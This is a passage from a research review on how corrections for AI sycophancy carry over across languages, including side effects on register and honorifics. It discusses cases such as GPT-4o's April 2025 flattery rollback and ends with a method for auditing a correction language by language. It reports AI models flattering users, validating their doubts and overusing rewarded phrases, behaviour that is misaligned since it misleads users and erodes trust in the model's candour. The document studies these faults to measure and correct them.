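Sycophancy fell by 73–82% in English and by 74–82% in the multilingual versions, so the correction seems to have transferred almost completely. But the multilingual figures are averages over languages, so the training could have had little effect in one of them.

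Ranaldi and Pucci also report the share of initially sycophantic answers that training corrected as 54% for Llama, 36% for Qwen and 30% for Gemma. This measure is inconsistent with the table, because Gemma's fall from 50% to 9% would require training to have corrected at least 82% of those answers. The direction of the result is clear, but its size is uncertain.

They then trained further on 600 examples in Italian, Spanish, Chinese and Swahili. Afterward, Llama was sycophantic in both English and Italian on 12% of questions, down from 78%, and in both English and Swahili on 24%, down from 91%. Because the training covered all four languages, these figures don't measure transfer from English alone.

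Ranaldi and Pucci list answer length among their measures but report no results for it, and they did not measure politeness or forms of address. Their factual tests gave the model either a wrong hint or no hint, so a model that had learned to contradict users who were right, as the steered model in *Dual-Stance Evaluation* did, could still have scored well.

The published examples suggest a side effect on how the model addresses users, which counts of agreement don't measure. An Italian history student asks whether it makes sense that the Roman Empire fell in 1492. The untrained model replies that it makes perfect sense and never addresses the student. The trained model begins *Stai confondendo* ("You are confusing"), using the familiar verb form rather than the polite *Sta confondendo*. In a Chinese example, the flattering answer uses the familiar 你 and the candid one uses the polite 您.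 These are a few chosen examples, so they don't show a trend. But contradicting or questioning people often means addressing them, so this type of correction could make the model choose between forms of "you" more often, even if its preference between them stayed the same.

### Which languages pick up the training

In *Donors and Recipients*, Dymkiewicz, Vulić and colleagues (2025) measured how unevenly the effects of training spread across tests and languages. They fine-tuned nine small models on one multiple-choice test in one language at a time, using LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. They then tested the models on every other combination of four tests and 11 languages.

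Training a model on a test in one language raised its scores on the same test in a second language by 1.25 percentage points on average, about 62% of the gain from training directly in the second language. The second language accounted for 75% of the variation in these gains, the training language for 9% and the model for 4%. In the next table, a loss is a drop of at least one point.

| Language | Average gain received | Average gain given to others | Tests with a loss |
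|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 2.13 | 1.18 | 8.9% |
| Italian | 1.69 | 1.24 | 3.6% |
| English | 1.30 | 1.53 | 4.7% |
| Chinese | 1.19 | 1.25 | 8.3% |
| French | 1.05 | 1.47 | 11.1% |
| Hindi | 0.84 | 0.98 | 10.3% |
| Bengali | 0.60 | 0.97 | 3.1% |

Bengali gained the least and had the fewest losses, while French had the most losses despite its abundant training text. A correction that has little effect in a language may therefore have few side effects there too. Some of the losses are probably due to chance, since one point is only four questions out of 400.

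Gains were larger between languages with similar syntax. The correlation between transfer and syntactic distance, a measure based on features such as word order, was −0.61. Differences in sound systems mattered much less. The correlation doesn't prove that syntax causes the effect, because Hindi and Bengali differ from the European languages in grammar and also have less training text. English helped Bengali more than Hindi did (0.91 points against 0.67), although Hindi is a much closer relative. The calculation also treats 110 pairs drawn from the same 11 languages as independent, which overstates the certainty of the result.

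Hindi and Bengali gained the least of the 11 languages, and they are the only two with honorific verb forms like those described earlier. Honorifics are very unlikely to explain the smaller gains, because the tests were multiple-choice and required almost no writing.

Similar grammar doesn't guarantee transfer between languages. Korean and Japanese have much the same word order and comparable systems of polite endings. Yet *Think Natively* (2025), which trained a model to reason in French or Japanese and tested it in nine other languages, reports the lowest generalization for Korean, at 0.0. It suggests that this is because Korean has a separate script and lacks close relatives. Reasoning is a different skill from candor, but the result is a reason not to assume that a correction tested in Japanese will work the same way in Korean.

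Transfer can be nearly complete between closely related languages. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026), a large study of reinforcement learning, found that training in French improved results on French tasks by 25.6 points, and that training only in Spanish came within one point of that gain on the same tasks. Swahili and Telugu benefited less from training in other languages and needed more training in the language itself.

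Training separately in each language can lower scores more than training in English does. *CroCo* (2026) compares English training data with data in the test language for Danish, German and Spanish, using three training methods. English data gave the higher average score in eight of the nine comparisons. With supervised fine-tuning, Danish data lowered the Danish average from 65.0 to 59.8, while English data lowered it only to 63.8.

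The effects of fine-tuning depend somewhat on the number of trainable weights. Dymkiewicz and colleagues varied this number by changing the rank of the LoRA adapter.

| Rank | Tests with a loss | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.8% | 0.49 |
| 32 | 7.7% | 0.82 |
| 64 | 13.0% | 0.93 |
| 128 | 18.8% | 0.92 |

Beyond rank 64, the average gain stopped growing, but losses kept becoming more common. Using the smallest adapter that corrects the target behavior might therefore avoid some side effects, although nobody has tested this for register.

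### Moving a personality into Korean and Chinese models

A developer who has kept the original weights can adjust the strength of fine-tuning, much as α adjusts the strength of steering. The developer subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones to get the difference, φ = θ_trained − θ_original, and can then add φ at any strength to another model derived from the same base model. This procedure is called model merging.

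In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) tried this across languages. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on English dialogues, 10,000 for each of ten settings (high or low on five personality traits). They added the resulting weight differences to a Korean and a Chinese version of the same model, with no further training. A GPT model scored the resulting models from 1 to 5 on an interview based on a personality questionnaire. These are the scores for extraversion, with the English fine-tuned models for comparison.

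| Model | Unchanged | High extraversion | Low extraversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.80 | 4.48 | 1.95 |
| Korean | 3.15 | 4.44 | 3.00 |
| Chinese | 2.25 | 3.75 | 2.13 |

Raising extraversion worked in all three languages, while lowering it worked in English but had almost no effect in Korean and Chinese. That is discouraging because corrections mostly try to reduce a behavior. Extraversion is also the trait that overlapped most with sycophancy in the experiments by Jain, Yost and Abdullah. The comparison isn't exact, because the merged models got the personality change at 1.4 times its original strength but kept only 60% of the weight changes from their own Korean or Chinese training.

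Another way to reduce a trait is to subtract φ instead of adding it. In English, subtracting the high-extraversion differences lowered the extraversion score from 2.80 to 1.35. Sun, Baek and Kim say that subtracting the low-trait differences raised scores, but their table shows scores falling for all five traits (agreeableness, for example, dropped from 4.24 to 3.60). The models also began to add disclaimers that an AI has no feelings.

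The likely reason is that all ten sets of differences overlapped, with cosines above 0.3. They came from similar conversations, so each contained a general conversational manner along with its trait, and subtracting any of them removed some of that manner. In Korean, this shared part could well include speech level, so merging in either high or low extraversion might shift verb endings the same way, but nobody has counted the endings.

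### Training can flatten register

The strongest evidence that training changes a model's register without anyone asking for it comes from English. *Answering in the User's Variety* (Kou, Li and colleagues, October 2026) examined ten families of open models whose developers had released a copy after every stage of training. The researchers wrote 287 requests in Standard American English and produced versions of each in six other varieties, including British English, African American English and Singlish, as well as in informal and formal Standard English.

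Their main measure is a convergence ratio:

convergence = (difference between the replies to the two versions) / (difference between the two versions)

The differences are in how densely the text uses a variety's typical features. A ratio of 1 means the replies differ as much as the requests do, and 0 means every user gets the same style. Words a reply copies from the request don't count.

In OLMo-2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the ratio for British spelling fell from 0.171 before post-training to 0.060 after. For informal English, it fell from 0.413 to 0.009 by the end of preference training. Preference training lowered the match with informal users in all ten families. Formality was the exception, as replies still became more formal when the request was formal (a ratio of 0.141 after preference training).

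The model could still write in other ways. When asked to use African American English, OLMo-2-7B used the dialect's features at 57% of the rate in authentic text, compared with 1% by default. Almost none of the training data targeted dialect, as only 0.81% of the prompts in its preference data contained recognizable dialect features.

All of this concerns varieties of one language, which has no polite verb endings. If Korean post-training had the same effect, the assistant would answer everyone in the polite *-yo* style, even users who write at the intimate level. That would be the opposite of the rude assistant in the report's opening example, and most strangers would hardly mind it. The training on warm answers described earlier pushed English replies toward the style of a close friend instead, so the direction of the shift probably depends on the style of the training answers.

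Kou and colleagues also found changes in the probabilities of replies that weren't visible in the replies themselves. They compared how much each training stage raised the probability of a reply that matched the user's variety and of a standard reply. After adjusting for reply length and how likely the replies already were, they found that preference training favored matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American English and Singlish in all ten families. A correction could similarly make intimate Korean endings more probable without making them appear, as happened below the threshold in the earlier invented example.

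To restore matching, the researchers added preference pairs that always favored the dialect reply. At the largest dose, this raised convergence on features outside the training by 0.043, but the model also used dialect when answering Standard English users (0.56 features per 100 words). The researchers then added pairs that penalized exaggerated dialect, and any dialect at all for Standard English users. In OLMo-2-1B, convergence rose by 0.173, with no detectable dialect in answers to Standard English users. The method still failed three of the five criteria the researchers had set in advance, and in Qwen3-8B the gain was only 0.017.

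For Korean, a developer could build similar pairs in which the answers are equally candid but only one fits the user's speech level. Some pairs should favor the polite answer and others the intimate one, or the model might learn to use one level for everyone.

### Prompting, steering and training compared

In *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (July 2026), Manev used all three methods on one model, Gemma 3 12B. Models often answer the same question differently in different languages, for example when the question is about someone with two nationalities. Manev tried to make the model answer English questions as it would in German, Spanish or Bulgarian.

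The written instruction was to take the perspective of a typical person from the country. The steering vector came from pairs of answers, each with one typical of English and one typical of the target language. Preference training used either the same pairs or 50 everyday scenarios per language, such as what to do with empty bottles in Germany.

The table shows how often answers matched those in the target language, averaged over the three languages for one way of choosing the pairs. It also shows how often the model chose the local custom over the English-speaking one in the everyday scenarios, and how much the same kind of score changed on unrelated factual questions.

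| Method | Answers matching the target language | Local customs chosen | Average change on unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 33% | |
| Written instruction | 76% | 86% | 0.004 |
| Steering | 75% | 33% | 0.020 |
| Training on factual pairs | 73% | 33% | 0.002 |
| Training on everyday scenarios | 73% | Not tested | 0.001 |

Steering disturbed unrelated answers about five times as much as the instruction did and more than ten times as much as training did, mostly making them worse. In one Spanish test, it worsened answers on 234 subjects and improved them on 58. Manev had chosen the layers and strengths that worked best on the target questions, so weaker steering might have done less damage.

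Manev rates the instruction best overall because it changed the target answers, had little effect on other facts and carried over to the everyday scenarios. For someone correcting a single habit, that carryover would be a side effect. The instruction was meant to change answers to factual questions, but it also changed which customs the model treated as normal in 53 percentage points more of the scenarios. An instruction to "answer like a blunt colleague" might likewise remove flattery but also make the model address users informally.

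These results favor training over steering, but only for facts. All the questions were in English, so the study can't show how the side effects differ by language. Manev also didn't measure register, and left Korean out of this part because its words split into tokens so differently that steering might not have worked properly.

### Written instructions in translation

Instructions against sycophancy have had mixed results across languages. Pokharel and Agrawal found that instructions to reason before answering reduced sycophancy most. The effect of asking about the user's belief in the third person varied by model, and in weaker models a lack of knowledge limited how much any instruction could help. Ranaldi and Pucci found that describing their three actions in a prompt corrected only 7–13% of sycophantic answers in English, far less than training did by the same measure. Translated instructions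 did not help in other languages.

Translation can also change how instructions affect one another. Mason (2026), in *Imperative Interference*, tested this on the system prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. A system prompt is the standing instructions a model gets before the user's message. Mason divided the prompt into 56 blocks, had Gemini translate it into Mandarin, French and Spanish, and wrote a test for each of the 22 blocks that could be removed safely. The user's message was always in English.

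With every block in place, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.85 out of 1 for following the English instructions and 0.74 for the Spanish ones. Mason then removed one block at a time and measured how the average score changed. A negative number means the model followed its instructions less well without the block.

| Removed block | English | Spanish | French | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No time estimates | −0.140 | +0.078 | −0.021 | −0.094 |
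| No overengineering | −0.098 | +0.033 | −0.020 | +0.074 |
| Objectivity | −0.054 | +0.102 | −0.032 | +0.015 |

Every removal hurt the model's performance in English, but most removals improved it in Spanish. In Spanish, the model did better overall without the instruction block about objectivity, which is presumably the closest to an instruction against sycophancy.

Mason's explanation is that commands carry a different social force in each language, so a long series of them reads as coming from one authority in English but as competing demands in Spanish. To test this, Mason turned the commands in a block about saving code into statements, for example replacing a command never to use a certain tool with a line listing the tool as disabled. The variance in adherence between languages, averaged over four models, fell by 81%, from 0.157 to 0.029. When Mason rewrote three Spanish blocks this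 way, the average effect of removing pairs of blocks went from slightly helpful (+0.010) to harmful (−0.055), as in English. The effects of some blocks that Mason hadn't rewritten changed too.

The evidence for the 81% reduction is weak. The p-value of 0.045 comes from ranking the rewritten block against 21 others, none of which changed as much. This is the lowest p-value possible with 22 blocks (1/22), and a single larger change among the others would have doubled it. The rewritten block also varied widely between languages before the rewrite, which left more room for improvement.

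The other results have similar problems. Each test had only three trials, at a setting where a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so the repeats add little information. The removal experiments used only Haiku, and Mason ran no statistical test of the difference between English and Spanish. The model graded its own answers for some of the 22 instructions, but the paper gives the number as 7 in one place and 18 in another. If Haiku grades differently when its instructions are in Spanish, part of the contrast could come from the grading.

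The rewriting changed more than the social force of the instructions. In Spanish, "you must proactively use" a tool became "status: available", which requires less of the model. Shorter, simpler lines may also be easier to translate. Mason's finding that instructions can interfere with each other in one language and not in another is worth checking with more models, but it doesn't yet establish that register is the cause.

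Rewording a prompt can also affect languages differently. In *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability* (2025), optimizing the system prompt made models reason more often in the question's language when that language had plenty of training text, but for Hindi the share of reasoning in English hardly changed. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) tested polite and impolite prompts in three languages and five models, and found that no level of politeness gave the best answers in all of them.

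Commands in a Korean system prompt need a speech level too. "Do not use" can be 사용하지 마 (*sayonghaji ma*, intimate) or 사용하지 마세요 (*sayonghaji maseyo*, polite). Mason's "disabled" would be 사용 안 함 (*sayong an ham*, "not in use"), the usual label in software menus, which has no speech level. A model might answer the user in the speech level of its instructions, even if the instruction is only about flattery.

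## What users and companies have seen in deployed assistants

Most of the experiments so far used small open models, but most people use large commercial assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Users have complained about odd behavior in their own languages, and the companies have published some measurements. This evidence can show that an assistant behaves differently in Korean and English in everyday use, but not that a particular correction caused the difference, because a company usually changes many things in one release and people who write in different languages may ask for different things. To isolate a correction, someone would have to give the same Korean prompts to two copies of the model that differ only in that correction, and outsiders rarely have such copies of a commercial model.

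### "I will catch you steadily"

In 2026, Chinese users made fun of ChatGPT for repeating 我会稳稳地接住你 (*wǒ huì wěnwěn de jiēzhù nǐ*), literally "I will catch you steadily". Wilkins's *ChatGPT Is Saying VWeird Things in Chinese* summarizes Zeyi Yang's WIRED article about it. ChatGPT uses the phrase to signal that it will talk about the user's feelings, and Chinese speakers find it irritating. Some drew ChatGPT as a giant airbag waiting to break someone's fall.

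The phrase also appears when users haven't mentioned any feelings. Machine Heart's *Why ChatGPT Repeats ‘I’ll Steadily Catch You’* describes users who asked for help with a product requirements document and got the same line at the end. According to index.vn, a news website, a programmer in Chongqing created a parody project called Jiezhu ("Catch") for April Fools' Day, and ChatGPT used the line when asked to write the code. OpenAI also joked about the phrase in April, with a sample image of a researcher looking disappointed that the model had learned it.

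One of WIRED's two explanations is translation. "I've got you" is a short, natural reassurance in English, but a literal Chinese version is longer and stiffer. Linguists have also noticed that ChatGPT's Chinese sentences follow English structure, for example by using too many prepositions.

The other explanation is that training rewarded the phrase until the model overused it, a problem known as mode collapse. Max Spero, who runs a company that detects AI writing, told WIRED that developers don't know how to teach a model that a good phrase stops being good after ten uses. Machine Heart also links the phrase to sycophancy, and raters who like reassurance could well have rewarded it.

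Neither explanation is enough by itself. In Wilkins's summary, mode collapse happens because raters prefer familiar phrases to foreign-sounding ones. If so, Chinese raters should have marked down a clumsy translation. Translation also can't explain why ChatGPT overuses 砍一刀 (*kǎn yī dāo*, roughly "slash the price"), because that phrase comes from advertisements for the Chinese shopping platform Pinduoduo.

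The two causes may have worked together. If raters rewarded "I've got you" in English, training could have strengthened reassurance in every language that shares the relevant features. The model might then have expressed that reassurance in Chinese with a near-literal translation. If so, ChatGPT should reassure English users about as often, but they wouldn't find the wording strange. Comparing how often the two phrases appear in matching English and Chinese conversations would test this, but so far the evidence for overuse consists of complaints and jokes.

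Machine Heart reports that other models, including Claude, also use the phrase. That makes a single decision at OpenAI a less likely cause, although other companies' models may have learned it from text ChatGPT wrote.

Whatever the cause, a developer who corrected flattery by penalizing English phrases such as "Great question!" would have had no reason to include the Chinese phrase. The English test could then find no flattery while Chinese users kept seeing the phrase.

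### Claude's values in 20 languages

Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (July 2026) is a much more systematic comparison. Researchers sampled 309,815 conversations in which a user had given Claude a subjective task, such as advising on a job offer. They drew equally on three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 languages people use most on Claude.ai, with roughly 5,000 conversations for each combination of model and language.

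Claude then marked whether the assistant's answers in each conversation expressed each of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy. The researchers looked for values that tend to appear together and reduced the list to four axes. For instance, an answer's position on the warmth–rigor axis depends on whether it expresses more values like encouragement or more values like accuracy. The table shows the languages that Anthropic names as the extremes of each axis.

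| Axis | Furthest toward the first end | Furthest toward the second end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference – caution | Arabic | English |
| Warmth – rigor | Hindi, Arabic | English, Russian |
| Depth – brevity | English | Arabic |
| Candor – execution | Dutch | Indonesian |

"Execution" means giving a polished, confident answer instead of drawing attention to uncertainty. Languages differed most on this axis and on warmth–rigor.

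Seoul Shinmun's *“영어 질문엔 논리, 한국어엔 공감”… AI 답변성향도 언어 따라 달랐다* (2026) reports that Claude's Korean answers were more empathetic, accepting and concise, while its English answers gave more weight to facts and logic. When asked the same question in both languages, Claude added a point about repairing the relationship to its Korean answer and one about the danger of delay to its English answer. The claim about Korean comes from the newspaper, as Anthropic doesn't discuss Korean in the text of its article.

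English is at an extreme on three of the four axes, so a developer who tested Claude only in English would see it at or near its most cautious and rigorous, and might decide that it didn't need a correction for flattery. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude more often affirmed people's ideas and work. The study doesn't show whether the ideas and work deserved it, so we can't conclude that Claude was more sycophantic in those languages. The difference is consistent with the earlier finding by Aldahlawi and colleagues that an older Claude model agreed with far more opinions in Arabic than in English.

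### Whether users' requests explain the difference

Anthropic tried to rule out the possibility that Hindi speakers ask for comfort more often by controlling for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed. In effect, this compares requests for comfort in Hindi with requests for comfort in English. Different requests are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, but they could be part of it, because broad labels may miss differences in what users want. For example, two people can ask for advice on the same family quarrel when one wants a plan and the other wants sympathy.

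Users also differ in ways the controls don't directly cover. Anthropic lists age, profession, region, tone and style as factors that might affect the answers. If Claude responds to the speech level Korean users type in, their grammar causes some of the difference between its Korean and English answers.

The warmth labels may favor some languages. Anthropic lists polite language among the features of Claude's warm answers in Hindi and Arabic, so a Hindi answer could get a warmth label for its honorifics when an English answer with the same content wouldn't.

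The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* reports that Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models under study, assigned the labels. Anthropic reviewed labels by hand and tested the method on 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but did not rule out remaining bias. Translation is an imperfect check on politeness labels, because a Hindi version may really be more polite than its English original.

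The four axes also capture only about 15% of the variation that remained after the controls, according to The Decoder.

Anthropic doesn't know what causes the differences between languages. It suggests that training Claude to express consistent values might work better in languages with plenty of data. If so, a correction would also work better in English than in Hindi. Anthropic also suggests that Claude might be more formal in languages whose training text is mostly professional writing. The company hasn't decided how much of the variation to remove, because some of it may reflect how speakers of each language expect to be spoken to.

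### From one Claude version to the next

The same study compares successive models, which is closer to a before-and-after test. Opus 4.6 leaned slightly toward deference (0.09 standard deviations from the overall average) and brevity (0.08). Opus 4.7 leaned toward caution (0.24) and depth (0.23). It more often challenged false assumptions and criticized users' work candidly, but users commented that it hedged more than other models.

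These differences are small. If positions on the deference–caution axis follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Opus 4.6 conversation would be more deferential than a randomly chosen Opus 4.7 one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the models were identical.

A developer who wanted less flattery, less hedging and shorter answers would have welcomed the drop in deference but not the extra hedging. But that hedging may not be a side effect of reducing deference. Anthropic attributes the differences between its models to character training and many other decisions, and it might have intended both changes.

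For each model, Anthropic reports these averages over all 20 languages combined. With about 5,000 conversations per model in each language, it could also check whether the change from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 was as large in Korean as in English. That would come closer than anything so far to measuring how a release changes an assistant in each language, though the release included more than one change.

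### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. This sycophancy was a side effect of the update, which was meant to make the default personality more intuitive and effective but relied too much on short-term feedback, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

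OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. This was only an early assessment, even though the company had full access to the model and the training data.

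Before the release, OpenAI ran four kinds of tests:

- automatic evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality
- hands-on sessions in which experienced staff judged how the model felt to use
- safety tests, mostly for harm by malicious users
- an A/B test, in which a small number of real users tried the new version

The automatic results generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. None of the tests used to decide whether to release the model measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI released it based on the user data, and later called that the wrong decision.

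The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce its worst effects. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

OpenAI reports none of these tests by language, so outsiders cannot tell from its account whether the update made ChatGPT as sycophantic in Korean as in English, or whether the Sunday-night instruction helped equally in both. That instruction was itself a correction, written in a hurry and presumably applied to users in every language.

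The expert sessions might have been the best chance to catch a change in register, since the testers were the ones who noticed the tone. But a tester can only notice rude verb endings in a language they speak well, and OpenAI doesn't mention which languages its testers used. In its first statement, the company acknowledged that no single default personality could suit 500 million weekly users across every culture. It promised more ways to customize ChatGPT and wider testing before release, but it didn't promise separate tests for each language.

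### The tests behind the October 2026 coverage

In October 2026, news sites again reported on OpenAI's efforts to make ChatGPT less sycophantic. One Hungarian article, PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, is based on a Digital Trends story. Its figures match those in the *GPT-5 System Card*, which OpenAI published in August 2025 with a model it has since replaced.

According to the card, OpenAI trained the model to be less sycophantic by scoring its answers in conversations resembling real use and using the score as a reward. It chose training over system prompts because it had found that prompts, though easier to change, have less effect.

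On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the standard GPT-5 model and 0.040 for the version that reasons before answering. PCWPlus reports the first figure to mean that 14.5% of answers were sycophantic, but OpenAI describes it only as a score for the level of sycophancy, which may not be a share of answers. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers became 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

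OpenAI doesn't break down any of these results by language, and the totals could hide a large difference between languages. Suppose a quarter of the answers to free users were in languages other than English, and sycophancy was equally common in all languages at first. An overall fall of 69% could then mean a fall of 69% in every language, or 85% in English and 21% in the other languages (0.75 × 85 + 0.25 × 21 = 69).

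Other tests in the card do cover more languages, including tests of harmful requests in several languages and MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam that professional translators translated into 13. The GPT-5 models did about as well on the translated exam as earlier models. This suggests that GPT-5 kept its knowledge in those languages, but a multiple-choice exam doesn't measure how a model treats users in conversation.

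If the scorer wrongly counted honorifics and humble forms as flattery, as human raters might, the reward would have discouraged those forms while the reported score improved. There is no evidence that this happened, but OpenAI doesn't describe how the scorer treated them, and the published results couldn't reveal such an error.

The card also can't show which side effects the correction caused in English. For example, the standard GPT-5 model did significantly worse than GPT-4o on tests involving hateful threats, but it was a new model with many differences in training. To attribute that result to the sycophancy reward, OpenAI would have to compare GPT-5 with a version trained without the reward.

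OpenAI separated free users from paying ones in its test with real users. It could also split the same kind of random sample by language if it collected enough answers in each language.

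## How to audit a correction language by language

A team that still has the original model can make the comparison that outsiders can't. It gives the original and the corrected model the same prompts in several languages, then checks whether anything besides the target behavior changed more in some languages than in English. A small team could work in this order:

1. Pick languages that separate grammar from resource level.
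2. Write some prompts natively in each language and translate the rest from English.
3. Run the original model, the corrected model and a control with a random change of the same size.
4. Score the target behavior and a fixed list of possible side effects.
5. Compare each language with English at equal success in correcting the target behavior.
6. Ask native speakers whether the changes made the answers worse.
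7. If they did, try a remedy and test it on new prompts.

Researchers have used most of these steps separately, but nobody appears to have published an audit that combines them.

### Languages and prompts

English, Japanese and Swahili are enough for a first audit. A side effect that appears only in Swahili suggests that resource level is the cause. One that appears only in Japanese suggests grammar, though Japanese also differs from English in script and tokenization. A team that finds a problem in Japanese should therefore test Korean, which has a different script but a comparable honorific system, before blaming honorifics. If the correction targets hedging, the audit should also include Turkish because of its evidentials.

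Using both translated and native prompts lets the team see whether a result depends on the translation, as Sattigeri's comparison of literal and adapted Hindi prompts suggests it can. Translated prompts keep the content the same across languages but can sound unnatural. Native prompts avoid that problem, but their content differs. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where translation alone was not enough. Government AI safety institutes had translated English safety prompts into nine languages, and one prompt in the Cantonese set concerned copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team judged the answers by Canadian law, under which the poem's copyright had expired, so the prompt no longer tested anything.

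The prompts also have to give the model someone to address, so they should say who the user is and where the assistant is running, for example a customer in a bank's app or a student using a homework helper. In Korean, some users should write at the polite level and others at the intimate level, in the same proportions for every version of the model.

### The random control

Any large enough change to a model's activations can disturb its answers. To measure how much of a side effect is specific to the correction, the team also tests a random vector of the same length at the same layer. Suppose register errors in Korean rise from 4% to 12% with the sycophancy vector and from 4% to 5% with a random one. Then about seven of the eight points come from the sycophancy vector's direction.

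A random vector is an easier control to beat if it is shorter than the real vector. In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026), vectors built for each language scored 65.87 on a math test, compared with 62.43 for random vectors of the same length, and scored higher in 10 of 12 languages. Another comparison in the same paper used random vectors of length 1, which may be shorter than the real ones.

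One random vector could be unusual by chance, so the team should try several. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026), which steered models to improve their cultural knowledge, averaged the effects of several random vectors and found the averages close to zero. But an average can be near zero because some vectors raise a score and others lower it. Since the correction is a single vector, the team should also look at the effect of each random vector individually.

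For fine-tuning, which has no vector to randomize, the nearest equivalent is to train a second copy of the model for the same number of steps on answers that the original model wrote, which should teach it almost nothing new. For a written instruction, the control could be an irrelevant instruction of similar length, in the same language and at the same speech level.

### What to score

The team should finalize its list of side effects before seeing any answers, as Ong and colleagues did with their 67 behaviors. Otherwise it could pick out whichever differences happened to look large. A shorter list is enough for an audit.

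| Behavior | What to record | A trap to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Agreement with false claims, and undeserved praise | Missing agreement that comes with a hedge |
| Justified agreement | Agreement with true claims | Testing only the false ones |
| Address form | Familiar, polite or no "you" | German *Sie* at the start of a sentence can also mean "she" or "they" |
| Honorific level | The ending of each sentence, with respect markers such as *-si-* counted separately | Korean 마셨어요 (*masyeosseoyo*, "drank") looks as if it contains *-si-*, but the syllable is part of the verb |
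| Evidentials | Whether the form fits the source given in the prompt | Turkish *geçmiş* ("the past") ends like an evidential |
| Certainty | How sure native speakers think the answer sounds | Using a translated list of English hedges |
| Length | Percentage change in characters within each language | Comparing token counts between languages |
| Accuracy | Correct answers to factual questions | Using questions the model already failed in that language |
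| Wrong-language output | Answers wholly or partly in another language | Leaving these answers out without reporting how many there were |

The sycophancy score has to include soft forms because a correction can turn one form into another. In *Beacon* (2025), steering removed much of a model's emotional validation, but cautious, hedged agreement made up a larger share of the remaining errors. The numbers are small (15 errors before steering and 11 after), but a score that counted only enthusiastic agreement would have overstated the improvement. Testing true claims as well as false ones helps detect the loss of justified agreement that *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* found.

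Wrong-language output needs checking first because it can distort the other scores. In one of the joint tests, 62% of the answers to Japanese prompts were in English. If a correction made the model answer in English more often, the number of polite Japanese endings would fall even if the remaining Japanese answers were as polite as before.

A multiple-choice test can help explain why a corrected model has stopped using honorifics. Each of Braun's Japanese items describes a relationship, such as a junior employee speaking to a client's senior manager, and offers five verb forms with the same meaning, only one of which has the right register. If the model still picks the right form on this test but no longer uses it in its own answers, the correction has changed the forms it tends to use without removing its knowledge of them. That should be easier to repair than lost knowledge.

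### Comparing languages at equal success

The simplest measure of a language-specific side effect is the change in that language minus the change in English:

D = (E_after − E_before) in the test language − (E_after − E_before) in English

Here E is the rate of the side effect, such as the percentage of answers with a register error. An answer has a register error if native speakers, given the context, find it too familiar or too distant. Subtracting the English change removes the effect that the correction has in every language. Using changes instead of raw rates also removes constant differences in how strict the raters are. If Korean raters always mark 3 percentage points more answers as errors than English raters do, those 3 points are in the Korean rate both before and after the correction, so they cancel out.

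But D can mislead when the correction works better in one language than in another. A correction that did nothing in Korean would probably have no side effects there either, and would look safe. The team should therefore also divide the side effect by the improvement that came with it:

R = (E_after − E_before) / (T_before − T_after)

T is the rate of the target behavior, in this case sycophancy. R is the number of points of side effect per point of correction.

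In an invented example, the team applies one correction in English and Korean.

| | English | Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 40% → 20% | 40% → 30% |
| Register errors | 2% → 3% | 4% → 12% |
| Reduction in sycophancy | 20 points | 10 points |
| Increase in register errors | 1 point | 8 points |
| R | 1 / 20 = 0.05 | 8 / 10 = 0.8 |

The language-specific side effect, D, is 8 − 1 = 7 points. R shows a bigger contrast, because each point of correction adds 16 times as many register errors in Korean as in English. If both effects are proportional to the dose, doubling the Korean dose would lower sycophancy to 20%, the English level, and raise register errors to 20%.

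Side effects may not be proportional to the dose, especially if verb endings switch at a threshold. Testing each language at several doses is safer than extrapolating. The auditor can then compare languages at the doses that reduced sycophancy by the same amount. Ong and colleagues used five doses, which would be enough to show a sudden jump.

R also becomes hard to interpret when the languages start at different rates. In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering*, models and settings that started with more sycophancy usually improved more (a correlation of 0.75), and the rates after steering tended to be in a narrow range. The same could happen across languages. Suppose sycophancy falls from 60% to 25% in one language and from 30% to 25% in another, and register errors rise by 3 points in both. R is 0.09 in the first and 0.6 in the second, although users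 of both now get the same amount of sycophancy and the same increase in errors. When starting rates differ this much, the team should compare side effects at equal final rates.

### How many answers the test needs

To detect a change from a rate of p₁ to a rate of p₂, each version of the model has to give about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent answers. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which means that it would detect a real change of this size four times out of five. For the Korean register errors, p₁ is 0.04 and p₂ is 0.12, so n is 7.85 × 0.144 / 0.0064, or about 180 answers from each version.

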